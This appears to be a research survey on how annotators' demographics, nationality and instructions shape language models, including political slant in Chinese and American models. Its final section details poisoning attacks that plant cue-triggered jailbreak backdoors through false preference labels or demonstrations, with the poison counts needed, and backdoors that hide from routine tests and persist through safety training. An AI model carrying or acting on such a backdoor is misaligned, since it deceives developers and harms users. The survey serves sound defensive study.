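The paper's introduction gives the same three differences as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points, all statistically significant. Each difference appeared only in the quality that had been rated. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

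Differences between groups of annotators persist after training, but the effects here were small. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as emotionally aware or not, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every hundred were marked as emotionally aware. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

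One reason may be that people within each group often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, with women and men both at 0.38. Conflicting labels within a group give a model a weak signal, even if the group's average differs from another group's.

Black and conservative participants had been more willing to call the original responses emotionally aware, so models trained on their ratings learned from a more generous standard. GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by its own standard, so the lower scores for models trained on these groups' ratings don't show that Black or conservative users would find those models less emotionally aware. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but two experts can't represent the groups in the study.

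### Compared with the developer's own choices

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and used the ratings, which allows a rough comparison. They tested different rating scales by merging points on the original five-point scale. They tried several ways of dealing with disagreement, and they compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt and favours those that do better than the group's average. The table gives the difference in toxicity score between the models each choice produced:

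| Choice | Options compared | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ratings | Women's or men's | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or take a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating or use only unanimous items | 0.203 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO, training on toxicity and emotional awareness together | 0.139 |

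In each of the last four rows, the first option produced the less toxic model. The training method also affected emotional awareness, which rose by 0.084 with DPO and 0.029 with GRPO.

Keeping only unanimous items left fewer examples to train on, so the largest difference in the table probably overstates the effect of how the team handled disagreement. But the amount of data doesn't explain all the differences. Averaging the ratings for each item and taking a majority vote both leave one label per item, yet averaging lowered toxicity by 0.229 and majority voting by only 0.158.

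Each item had about three raters and five possible ratings, so many items must have had no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than keeping one randomly chosen rating, which lowered toxicity by 0.146. A developer who used more raters or a simpler scale might lose less by voting.

The comparison suggests that a developer concerned about who the annotators are should also examine how the project combines their ratings. The size of each gap depends on the options Ali's team chose to compare, so the results don't establish a general ranking. Groups that differed more, or a topic on which they disagreed more, could have produced a larger effect.

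The models also limit the conclusions. They had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and all had their safety training weakened or removed. Two of them scored about 24% and 25% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where random guessing earns 25%. A large commercial model with extensive safety training might respond differently to the same ratings. Prompts about gender also provide little evidence about how annotators influence medical advice or computer code.

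### The missing comparison between countries

Ali's team recruited in two countries but didn't train separate models on American and German ratings. The study's supplement compares the ratings, adjusting for gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. The largest difference was for helpfulness, where Germans had 14% lower odds of giving a higher rating, but this could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.073).

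This doesn't prove that people in the two countries judge alike. For toxicity, the German odds were 7% lower, but the reported p-value implies that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% lower to 7% higher. That range includes a difference as large as the one between men and women. The Germans also read machine-translated responses, so translation could have created or hidden a difference. Comparing two wealthy Western countries is a weak test of whether nationality matters in a workforce that includes people in Kenya, India and the Philippines.

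A brief search found no experiment that trains otherwise identical models on ratings from different countries. *CARE* (2025), one of the closest studies, trained language models on human preferences about culture-specific questions. One of its tests compared an original eight-billion-parameter Llama model with versions trained on general preferences and on cultural ones. General abilities hardly changed, so cultural training needn't make a model worse at other tasks. The test compared kinds of preference data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the annotators' nationality.

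*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) compared training on one country's material with training on material from all countries. It trained models on Reddit and Yahoo posts to ask questions more like people in each country do. A country-specific model matched people's linguistic style best, and its closest match was for Brazil. But on the topics people asked about, only two of the trained versions did better than prompting a model without this training. The results show that a model can pick up national habits from text, which is different from picking up national values from annotators' ratings.

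No one has yet tested directly whether the annotators' country affects a trained model, so the evidence is indirect, and the size of any effect between two particular countries is unknown.

### Instructions that shape the labels

The task and the developer's instructions limit which judgements annotators can pass on to a model. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that crowdworkers had written to test language understanding. It looked for recurring wording in the examples given to workers, then counted how often the workers repeated it.

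In the instructions for one reading-comprehension dataset, about 36% of the sample questions began with some version of "What is the name", as did about 59% of the questions workers then wrote. Across all the datasets, the most common pattern appeared in 73% of the sample questions and 61% of the questions workers wrote. For two datasets, Parmar and colleagues compared questions written by workers who had and hadn't seen examples. The dominant pattern was much less common when workers had seen no examples, which is good evidence that the examples led workers to use it.

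The effect carried over to models. Smaller models trained only on questions that followed the dominant pattern scored 24.5% lower on questions that didn't follow it than on those that did. Larger models scored 8.3% lower. Much of this narrowness came from the people who wrote the instructions.

These figures don't transfer directly to preference data, because workers who choose between two finished answers have no sample questions to imitate. But instructions can influence rankings by telling workers what to value. They can also do so less openly. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) notes that defining some categories in more detail than others can give the more detailed ones more weight.

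In one example, Siththaranjan's team used a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The team trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. It then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, by having each reward model score a safe answer and a harmful one.

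The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, against 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. But on ordinary answers, the harmlessness model matched people's choice of the more helpful one only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. The helpfulness and harmlessness data may also contain different kinds of conversation, so the raters' instructions may not account for the whole gap. Even so, changing the raters' nationality while keeping the instructions the same seems unlikely to have a comparable effect.

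### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also remove annotators from some judgements. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. The principles replace many people's opinions about what is harmful. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and risks imposing a narrow set of values.

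Here the influence passes to the people who write the principles and to the model that interprets them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares human and AI labels as training data for simulating different countries' values. It notes that labels from a GPT model are more consistent in format than human ones but may inherit that model's biases.

Consistent labels can hide disagreement between people. If 55% of annotators prefer y and each item goes to a different person, the data has a 55–45 split. A judge model that leans slightly towards y and gives the same verdict every time produces a 100–0 split, even before training amplifies the difference. However, outsiders can read and criticise a written principle if the developer publishes it, whereas the shared leanings of a group of contractors are much harder to discover.

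### Candidate answers that are too alike

Even without strict instructions or an AI judge, annotators can't choose an answer they aren't shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) show how serious this limit is in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each person chose the best of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts in their own language (Indian participants could see Hindi or English).

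Each set had four answers. The researchers selected three to express different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. Most sets varied along one of two dimensions that researchers often use to compare cultures: traditional and religious values against secular ones, or economic and physical security against individual self-expression. In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions.

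Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' scores. The slant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved the other way. Preference tasks usually use at most four answers per prompt. When a model generated four answers to one prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and one that stressed security 30% of the time.

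In one example from the research, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious annotator has to choose on some other basis, such as warmth or length. The label accurately records that choice but contains no information about religion, so the reward model can't learn from it that this annotator's values differ from anyone else's.

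To test how much this matters, Zhang's team replaced human annotators with a GPT-4o judge that always chose the answer closer to one particular value, such as traditional belief. They trained two Llama models on these choices with several methods, including DPO and GRPO. When the training used ordinary candidate answers, the trained models beat the originals on the chosen value only about as often as chance, even if the candidates came from 21 different models.

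The judge's preferences were far more uniform than those of any real group of annotators, but they barely changed the models' behaviour because the candidate answers were so similar. A developer who hired only deeply religious annotators but kept the same kind of candidate answers should therefore expect little change in how the model talks about religion.

To remedy this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together and told it to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results. On a hand-labelled sample, it was right 86% of the time about traditional and secular values and 78% about security and self-expression. But it judged every version of the experiment, so its errors are unlikely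 to explain such a large improvement.

More varied candidates would also make the annotators' identity matter more. Zhang's team used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and each country has a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers could train one model on each country's subset and measure directly how the models differ.

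## Can the national slant of released models be traced to annotators?

The national slant of released models mostly cannot be traced to annotators. Models from different countries do have different slants, and some of these appear only after post-training, the stage in which annotators work. But post-training is also shaped by the developer's instructions, answers written by other AI models and, in China, legal requirements. None of the studies of released models described here changes only the annotators.

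### Rival explanations

Suppose a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Its annotators may have marked down answers about them, but there are at least five other possible causes. Each would require a different comparison to isolate:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Different base models given identical post-training |
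| Prompt language | One model asked the same question in several languages |
| Developer's instructions | The same starting model and annotators with different guidelines |
| National law | One developer's models for two jurisdictions, or before and after a law takes effect |
| Filters outside the model | The company's public chatbot against the same model run on someone else's computer |
| Annotators | The same starting model, task and guidelines with different annotators |

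Researchers most often compare a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with its tuned version. This can show whether a slant arose in pretraining or post-training, but not which part of post-training caused it. Comparing American models with Chinese ones is weaker still because, as *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out, models from different countries differ in regulation, training data, design and tuning all at once.

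### American opinions before and after tuning

The best-known evidence that annotators influence a model's opinions comes from the United States. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. For each question, they calculated

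similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers, and distance is how many steps along the answer scale, on average, the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. If 60% of a group choose the first of four answers and 40% choose the second, a model that always chooses the first is 0.4 steps away and scores 0.87.

The table compares an OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback:

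| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model was less similar to every group, but similarity fell less for liberals and high earners. It fell partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people in any group disagree. The RLHF formula predicts this kind of amplification when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is small.

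Santurkar and colleagues observe that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the labellers who answered the InstructGPT survey, many of whom were young and had degrees. But they warn against treating this as proof, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed who labelled the data for its commercial models.

The labellers' nationality fits the pattern less well. More than 40% of those who answered that survey were from Bangladesh or the Philippines, which are both highly religious, yet the tuned models leaned towards the views of Americans who weren't highly religious. The contractors may have been less religious than their compatriots, or OpenAI's instructions and screening may have mattered more than their beliefs.

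AI21's tuned model remained closer to the opinions of people earning under $30,000 (0.813) than to those of people earning $100,000 or more (0.790), much like the base models. Human feedback therefore doesn't automatically move a model towards wealthier people's opinions. The two companies may have used different annotators, instructions and training methods, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference between their models.

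### Shifts without human raters

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, extended the comparison to other countries. They used 245 questions that representative samples in seven countries had answered. Meta's Llama 2 base model was 0.3 percentage points closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, and its tuned version was 4.5 points closer. Tuning also increased the model's lean toward American over Chinese opinion from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, but the tuned model was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Tuning didn't significantly change how close the model was to German or Australian opinion relative to American opinion.

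Ryan and colleagues found similar trends in all four of the preference-tuned models they studied. Only Llama 2 Chat had learned from human preferences. For the other three, GPT-4 rather than people had judged which answers were better, so the nationality of human raters can't directly explain the shift in those models. Annotators may still have influenced them indirectly, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with human feedback.

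Another test points to an earlier stage of post-training. Models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. When developers tuned Mistral's base model on example answers, its accuracy rose by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. The preference tuning that followed had a much smaller effect. If annotators contributed to this gap, it was more likely those who wrote or selected the example answers than those who compared answers for preference tuning.

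A reward model can also have a strong national slant without passing it on to the language model it helps train. Ryan's team used Starling, a reward model trained on GPT-4's judgements, to score each of 181 countries as an answer to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Starling's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions of foreign countries in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model trained with Starling barely shared that ranking. It ranked countries much as other models built on the same base did, probably because preference tuning included few such questions.

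### Values from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it has leanings before any training on annotators' labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this by holding the preference data constant and changing the base model. Isolating the effect of annotators would require holding the base model constant and changing the annotators.

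They first examined ten existing reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models before any preference tuning.

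Christian's team then trained new reward models on both base models, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Training on roughly 100,000 preferences or more largely removed it. Models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned even further towards relationships than those built on Gemma, and 100,000 preferences didn't close that gap.

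Two projects could therefore hire the same annotators, collect the same labels and still get models with different values. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so the experiment provides little evidence about nationality. It does show why outsiders can't infer annotators' values from a finished model alone.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, also found political leanings early in training. They sampled documents from the training data of three openly documented model families. There were between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (r = 0.88). A correlation over eight issues can't establish cause, but most base models already showed this pattern,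 so annotators are unlikely to be the main source of these leanings.

### Chinese models and state narratives

The differences between countries are clearest on political subjects. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages per model. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, and Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders less favourably.

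That comparison changes the model's origin and the prompt language together. Buyl and colleagues also analysed the two separately and found that both mattered, but they didn't try to identify causes. They found marked differences between models from the same country, which suggests that a developer's choices can matter as well as its country. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values more than xAI's Grok did, and Baidu's model leaned further towards China and Russia than Alibaba's.

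The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models for state propaganda, comparing three from DeepSeek with four from the US developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025. One of them, V3.1, did so in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

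CAISI has an interest in the result. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI's test covered Chinese narratives, so it couldn't show whether American models repeat American ones. The gap between DeepSeek and the American models is still informative, but the evaluation did not examine who labelled DeepSeek's data.

CAISI's next evaluation shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. (These figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.) The developer and the law were the same in both languages, but the pretraining text,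 the instructions and the annotators may have differed, and any of these could explain the gap.

Other audits found less difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* put more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and got almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reported that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when asked in English and Mandarin about false pro-Beijing claims. The audits used different models and questions. Filters on public chatbots could also make answers more uniform than those of the underlying models.

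A small audit, in which six models answered seven questions about the war in Ukraine, suggests that a model can pick up a foreign government's views from text. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin claims, according to an article by the think tank CEPA that StopFake republished. Russian-language web text seems a likelier source of those claims than annotators, though seven questions are too few to establish this.

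### Before and after tuning in Chinese models

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that post-training creates national slant. It compares the base and tuned versions of seven models from seven companies, three Western and four Chinese. Each model read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first answer wouldn't be mistaken for a political preference.

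The scores below are for the four Chinese models with English prompts. Zero is neutral, and a positive score means the model favours China. I calculated Yi's base score from its tuned score and the reported change.

| Model | Developer | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 |

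These scores are log-odds, so Qwen went from nearly even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction Bladon and Bent expected from where each developer is based. With so few models, this could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also considers the size of each shift gives p = 0.032.

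The title attributes the change to humans, but the experiment shows only that it arises in post-training, which can include AI-written answers and company policy as well as human labels. The experiment may also miss leanings in the base models that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. GLM's base version behaved very differently from the others, possibly because Zhipu had already trained it on instructions.

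The four Chinese models' results are also hard to explain by annotator nationality alone. If Chinese annotators reliably produced pro-China models, and these companies mostly hired Chinese annotators, the four models should have had more similar results. Only Qwen clearly favoured China, yet in Buyl's study a larger version of Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was. Asking models to describe politicians evidently measures something different from asking them to judge military clashes, so one score can't capture a model's national slant.

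### State rules and company instructions

Chinese law gives developers a direct reason to control political answers, whatever their annotators think. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content, which require companies to filter content and penalise those that don't. An annotator who marks down an answer about Tiananmen may be following a guideline that implements these rules. The label would then reflect state policy, and an annotator in Nairobi following the same guideline could produce the same label.

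Evidence from inside the models fits this account but doesn't prove it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 and found that politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group of topics. They didn't stand out in the same comparison for Llama 2. The paper doesn't claim that Alibaba did this deliberately, because this kind of comparison can't distinguish intended changes from side effects.

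*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested ten models with requests that kept the same substance but changed the political target or the potential to help people organise. This design checks whether a model refuses the kinds of requests a censor would block, without relying on comparisons between countries. It can't show whether any such pattern came from training text, guidelines or annotators.

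A slant can also pass from one model to another without new annotators. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carries over to models distilled from it, meaning models trained on R1's answers. A company that hired only American annotators could still end up with a model that has part of R1's political slant if it distilled that model from R1.

Researchers disagree about how easily later training can remove a model's national slant. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes work in which developers fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it had refused. This reduced political refusals and preserved the model's reasoning ability. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove Chinese state messaging. Both could be right, since a model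 may stop refusing a question and still answer it from the government's point of view.

### Did annotators in Africa teach chatbots to say "delve"?

The most popular claim about annotators' nationality is that it explains why chatbots use "delve" much more often than most people do. According to this claim, annotators in Africa, where the word is supposedly more common in formal English, rewarded answers that contained it. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that complaints about the word have come mainly from richer countries, while the people who provide feedback typically work in poorer ones.

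The claim is true only if African annotators rated enough of the relevant answers and liked "delve" more than other annotators would have, and if training passed that preference on. Some evidence supports the last step. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) tested Llama models and concluded that human feedback might contribute to the overuse of certain words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* then found that human evaluators favoured 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused.

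A small preference among annotators could be enough to make a chatbot overuse a word. If 55% of annotators preferred an answer with "delve" to an otherwise identical one without it, ideal RLHF training with a β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the first answer by about 7. A chatbot's heavy use of the word therefore doesn't mean that its annotators used it heavily or even liked it much.

There is much less evidence for the African part of the claim. Only one labeller in the InstructGPT survey, a Zimbabwean, reported an African nationality, though the survey was small and doesn't cover later teams. The 2024 paper recruited 201 people in India to choose between versions of scientific abstracts with and without the overused words. A preference among Indian participants wouldn't show whether Africans or Americans share it.

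The rating task itself may lead models to overuse certain words. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests that evaluators who skim unfamiliar text may treat such words as a sign of quality, which people in any country might do. Researchers could test whether African annotators are the cause by giving the same pairs of answers to people in Nigeria, Kenya, India, Britain and the United States, then training otherwise identical models on each group's choices. Measuring how often Nigerians write "delve" wouldn't settle the question, because the words people use may differ from the words they reward.

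### What annotators can account for

Annotators as a group probably help explain some features of released models, such as their frequent use of particular words. Controlled experiments that train models on different groups' ratings show that differences between the groups can carry over into the models, so a national effect is possible. But nobody has measured how much of any slant in the released models examined here comes from the annotators' country.

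Refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing censors come mainly from the developer and the state, even if annotators entered some of the labels. Hiring annotators elsewhere would change little if they followed the same guidelines. The shift towards American opinion in models that GPT-4 rated comes from the developers' choice of data and judge, and any influence from human annotators was indirect.

To narrow the uncertainty, outsiders would need to know where a developer's annotators came from, what instructions they received and which judgements an AI model made instead. OpenAI published some of this information for InstructGPT in 2022, but Ryan and colleagues found that most creators of human-written preference datasets since then had not reported their annotators' demographics.

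## Deliberate mislabelling: what poisoning experiments show

Deliberate mislabelling has changed how models behave in laboratory experiments, sometimes with only a few hundred bad examples. It works best when the attacker can write the text that a model learns to imitate. Attackers who could only mislabel comparisons have generally had to corrupt a larger share of the data, about 5% in the experiment closest to an ordinary annotator's job. Later training on clean data often suppresses the planted behaviour.

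Honest differences of judgement shift a model a little on many inputs, whereas a saboteur is more likely to want a large change that nobody notices. An annotator who simply gave wrong labels would make the model slightly worse in general, and the developer's tests might show it. Researchers have therefore concentrated on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen cue, so the model behaves normally in ordinary tests.

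### False preference labels

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attack by an annotator on a safety project. The researchers used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. For each comparison, one person had written the prompt and then chosen the less harmful of two answers. The researchers altered part of the dataset to imitate an annotator who adds a cue to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer to those prompts as better. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the cue is present.

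They then trained reward models and language models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the smaller size. The third and fourth columns show how often the reward model scored the safe answer above the harmful one:

| False comparisons | Number | Safe answer scored higher, no cue | Safe answer scored higher, cue present | Backdoor in the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
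| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

With only 0.5% false comparisons (212 in all), the reward model's accuracy on cued inputs fell from about 75% to 44%, averaged over the two model sizes. Accuracy below 50% means that the model favours the harmful answer more often than the safe one. Accuracy without the cue hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

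Getting the behaviour into the final language model was much harder, and required poisoning about 5% of the data at both model sizes. In this stage the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker controls neither the answers nor the scores. The language model can learn to misbehave on cue only if it produces harmful answers to prompts containing the cue and receives a high reward for them. If 0.5% of prompts contain the cue, only one prompt in 200 gives it a chance to do so. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF resists sabotage because it already has to cope with honest annotators who often disagree.

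A backdoor limited to one harmful subject needed only 3%, but it had little effect on other subjects.

The attack depends on how the developer organises the work. Rando and Tramèr assumed that one annotator writes and labels each prompt, that nobody checks for hostile labels, and that the developer uses the same prompts again when training the language model. Anthropic's project worked roughly this way. In NVIDIA's project, the prompts came from existing collections, so an annotator couldn't have added a cue to them, and at least three people labelled each item. Rando and Tramèr think a 5% poisoning rate is probably impractical for a real attacker.

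Other teams have given the attacker different powers. In RLHFPoison (2024), the attacker could only reverse the labels on existing comparisons. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), this made the trained model's answers much longer when the cue was present, which would cost a developer money but is hardly dangerous. In Best-of-Venom (2024), the attacker could insert or replace whole comparisons, including the answers. Kusaka and colleagues consider this attacker stronger than the typical malicious annotator.

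Developers who use DPO may be more exposed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a small Qwen model during DPO training. The model gave harmful answers to 92.8% of cued requests when 1.5% of the comparisons were false, and to all cued requests when 2% were false.

But DPO doesn't always pass on a false preference so efficiently. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) made 10% of the comparisons false to get two models to volunteer negative opinions about AI. The models learned to favour such answers, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. One possible reason is that DPO makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, which doesn't necessarily make it likely overall. The share of false comparisons an attacker needs therefore seems to vary with the behaviour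 and the training settings, so neither 5% nor 2% should be treated as a general threshold.

### Bad examples that the attacker writes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can write a fixed number of training examples in full, as an annotator who writes demonstrations could. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

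"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" first tested poisoning during pretraining. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish when a cue appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100.

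The largest models here were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or fewer than two word-sized pieces in every million. Researchers had previously expressed the danger as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer because they learn from more text.

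Annotators don't usually write pretraining text, so the team's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to them. In one, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but hid bad examples in the data that taught it to comply when the cue was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of bad examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

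The researchers fitted a formula to these results in which the number of bad examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By this formula, an attacker facing 100,000 examples instead of 1,000 would need only three or four more bad ones to achieve the same success rate. The researchers caution that several formulas would fit equally well, so this one should be read only as a description of their data.

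They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained to switch from English to German on cue as a harmless stand-in for sabotage. Between 50 and 90 bad examples were enough to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ninety examples are 0.09% of the larger dataset.

The number of bad examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. The learning rate controls how much each batch of examples can change the model. When the researchers lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90.

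### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

None of these experiments tested an attack through the full training of a commercial model. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training, and their tests suggest that many backdoors would fade.

In one test, they took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the language-switching backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 it worked less than 30% of the time. The same kind of training nearly eliminated the behaviour in a smaller model whose pretraining data the team had poisoned. In the Llama experiment, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

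The German test may overstate how well the defence works, because the corrective examples taught the models not to answer in German, which was what the backdoor made them do. A developer who doesn't know which behaviour a saboteur has planted can't target the correction as precisely, although ordinary safety training would cover an obvious target such as compliance with harmful requests.

Earlier evidence is mixed. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that backdoors they had trained into their own models survived standard safety training, especially in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Souly's team notes that this set-up may be more realistic than its own in some respects. However, the Anthropic researchers controlled the training and didn't have to insert the backdoors through a few annotators' labels.

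### Poisoning more than one stage

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether clean preference training makes bad demonstrations harmless, using four Llama and Qwen models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. They corrupted the demonstrations, the comparisons or both, and measured how often the final model gave harmful answers to cued requests.

When the team corrupted only the demonstrations, altering 2% of the examples that taught the models to refuse (about 90 of 4,500), the models gave harmful answers to more than 90% of cued requests. Clean preference training, by DPO or reinforcement learning, then reduced that figure to nearly zero.

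But the clean training had only suppressed the behaviour. On the smallest Qwen model, corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the DPO comparisons produced harmful answers to every cued request. Corrupting only refusal examples, even 4% of them, produced no harmful answers.

Sanderson's team describes the 0.5% and 1% as a total budget of 1.5%, but these are shares of different datasets. The combined attack used roughly 23 bad demonstrations and 425 bad comparisons. It achieved more with fewer bad examples than the attack on comparisons alone, which used about 640 for its 92.8% result.

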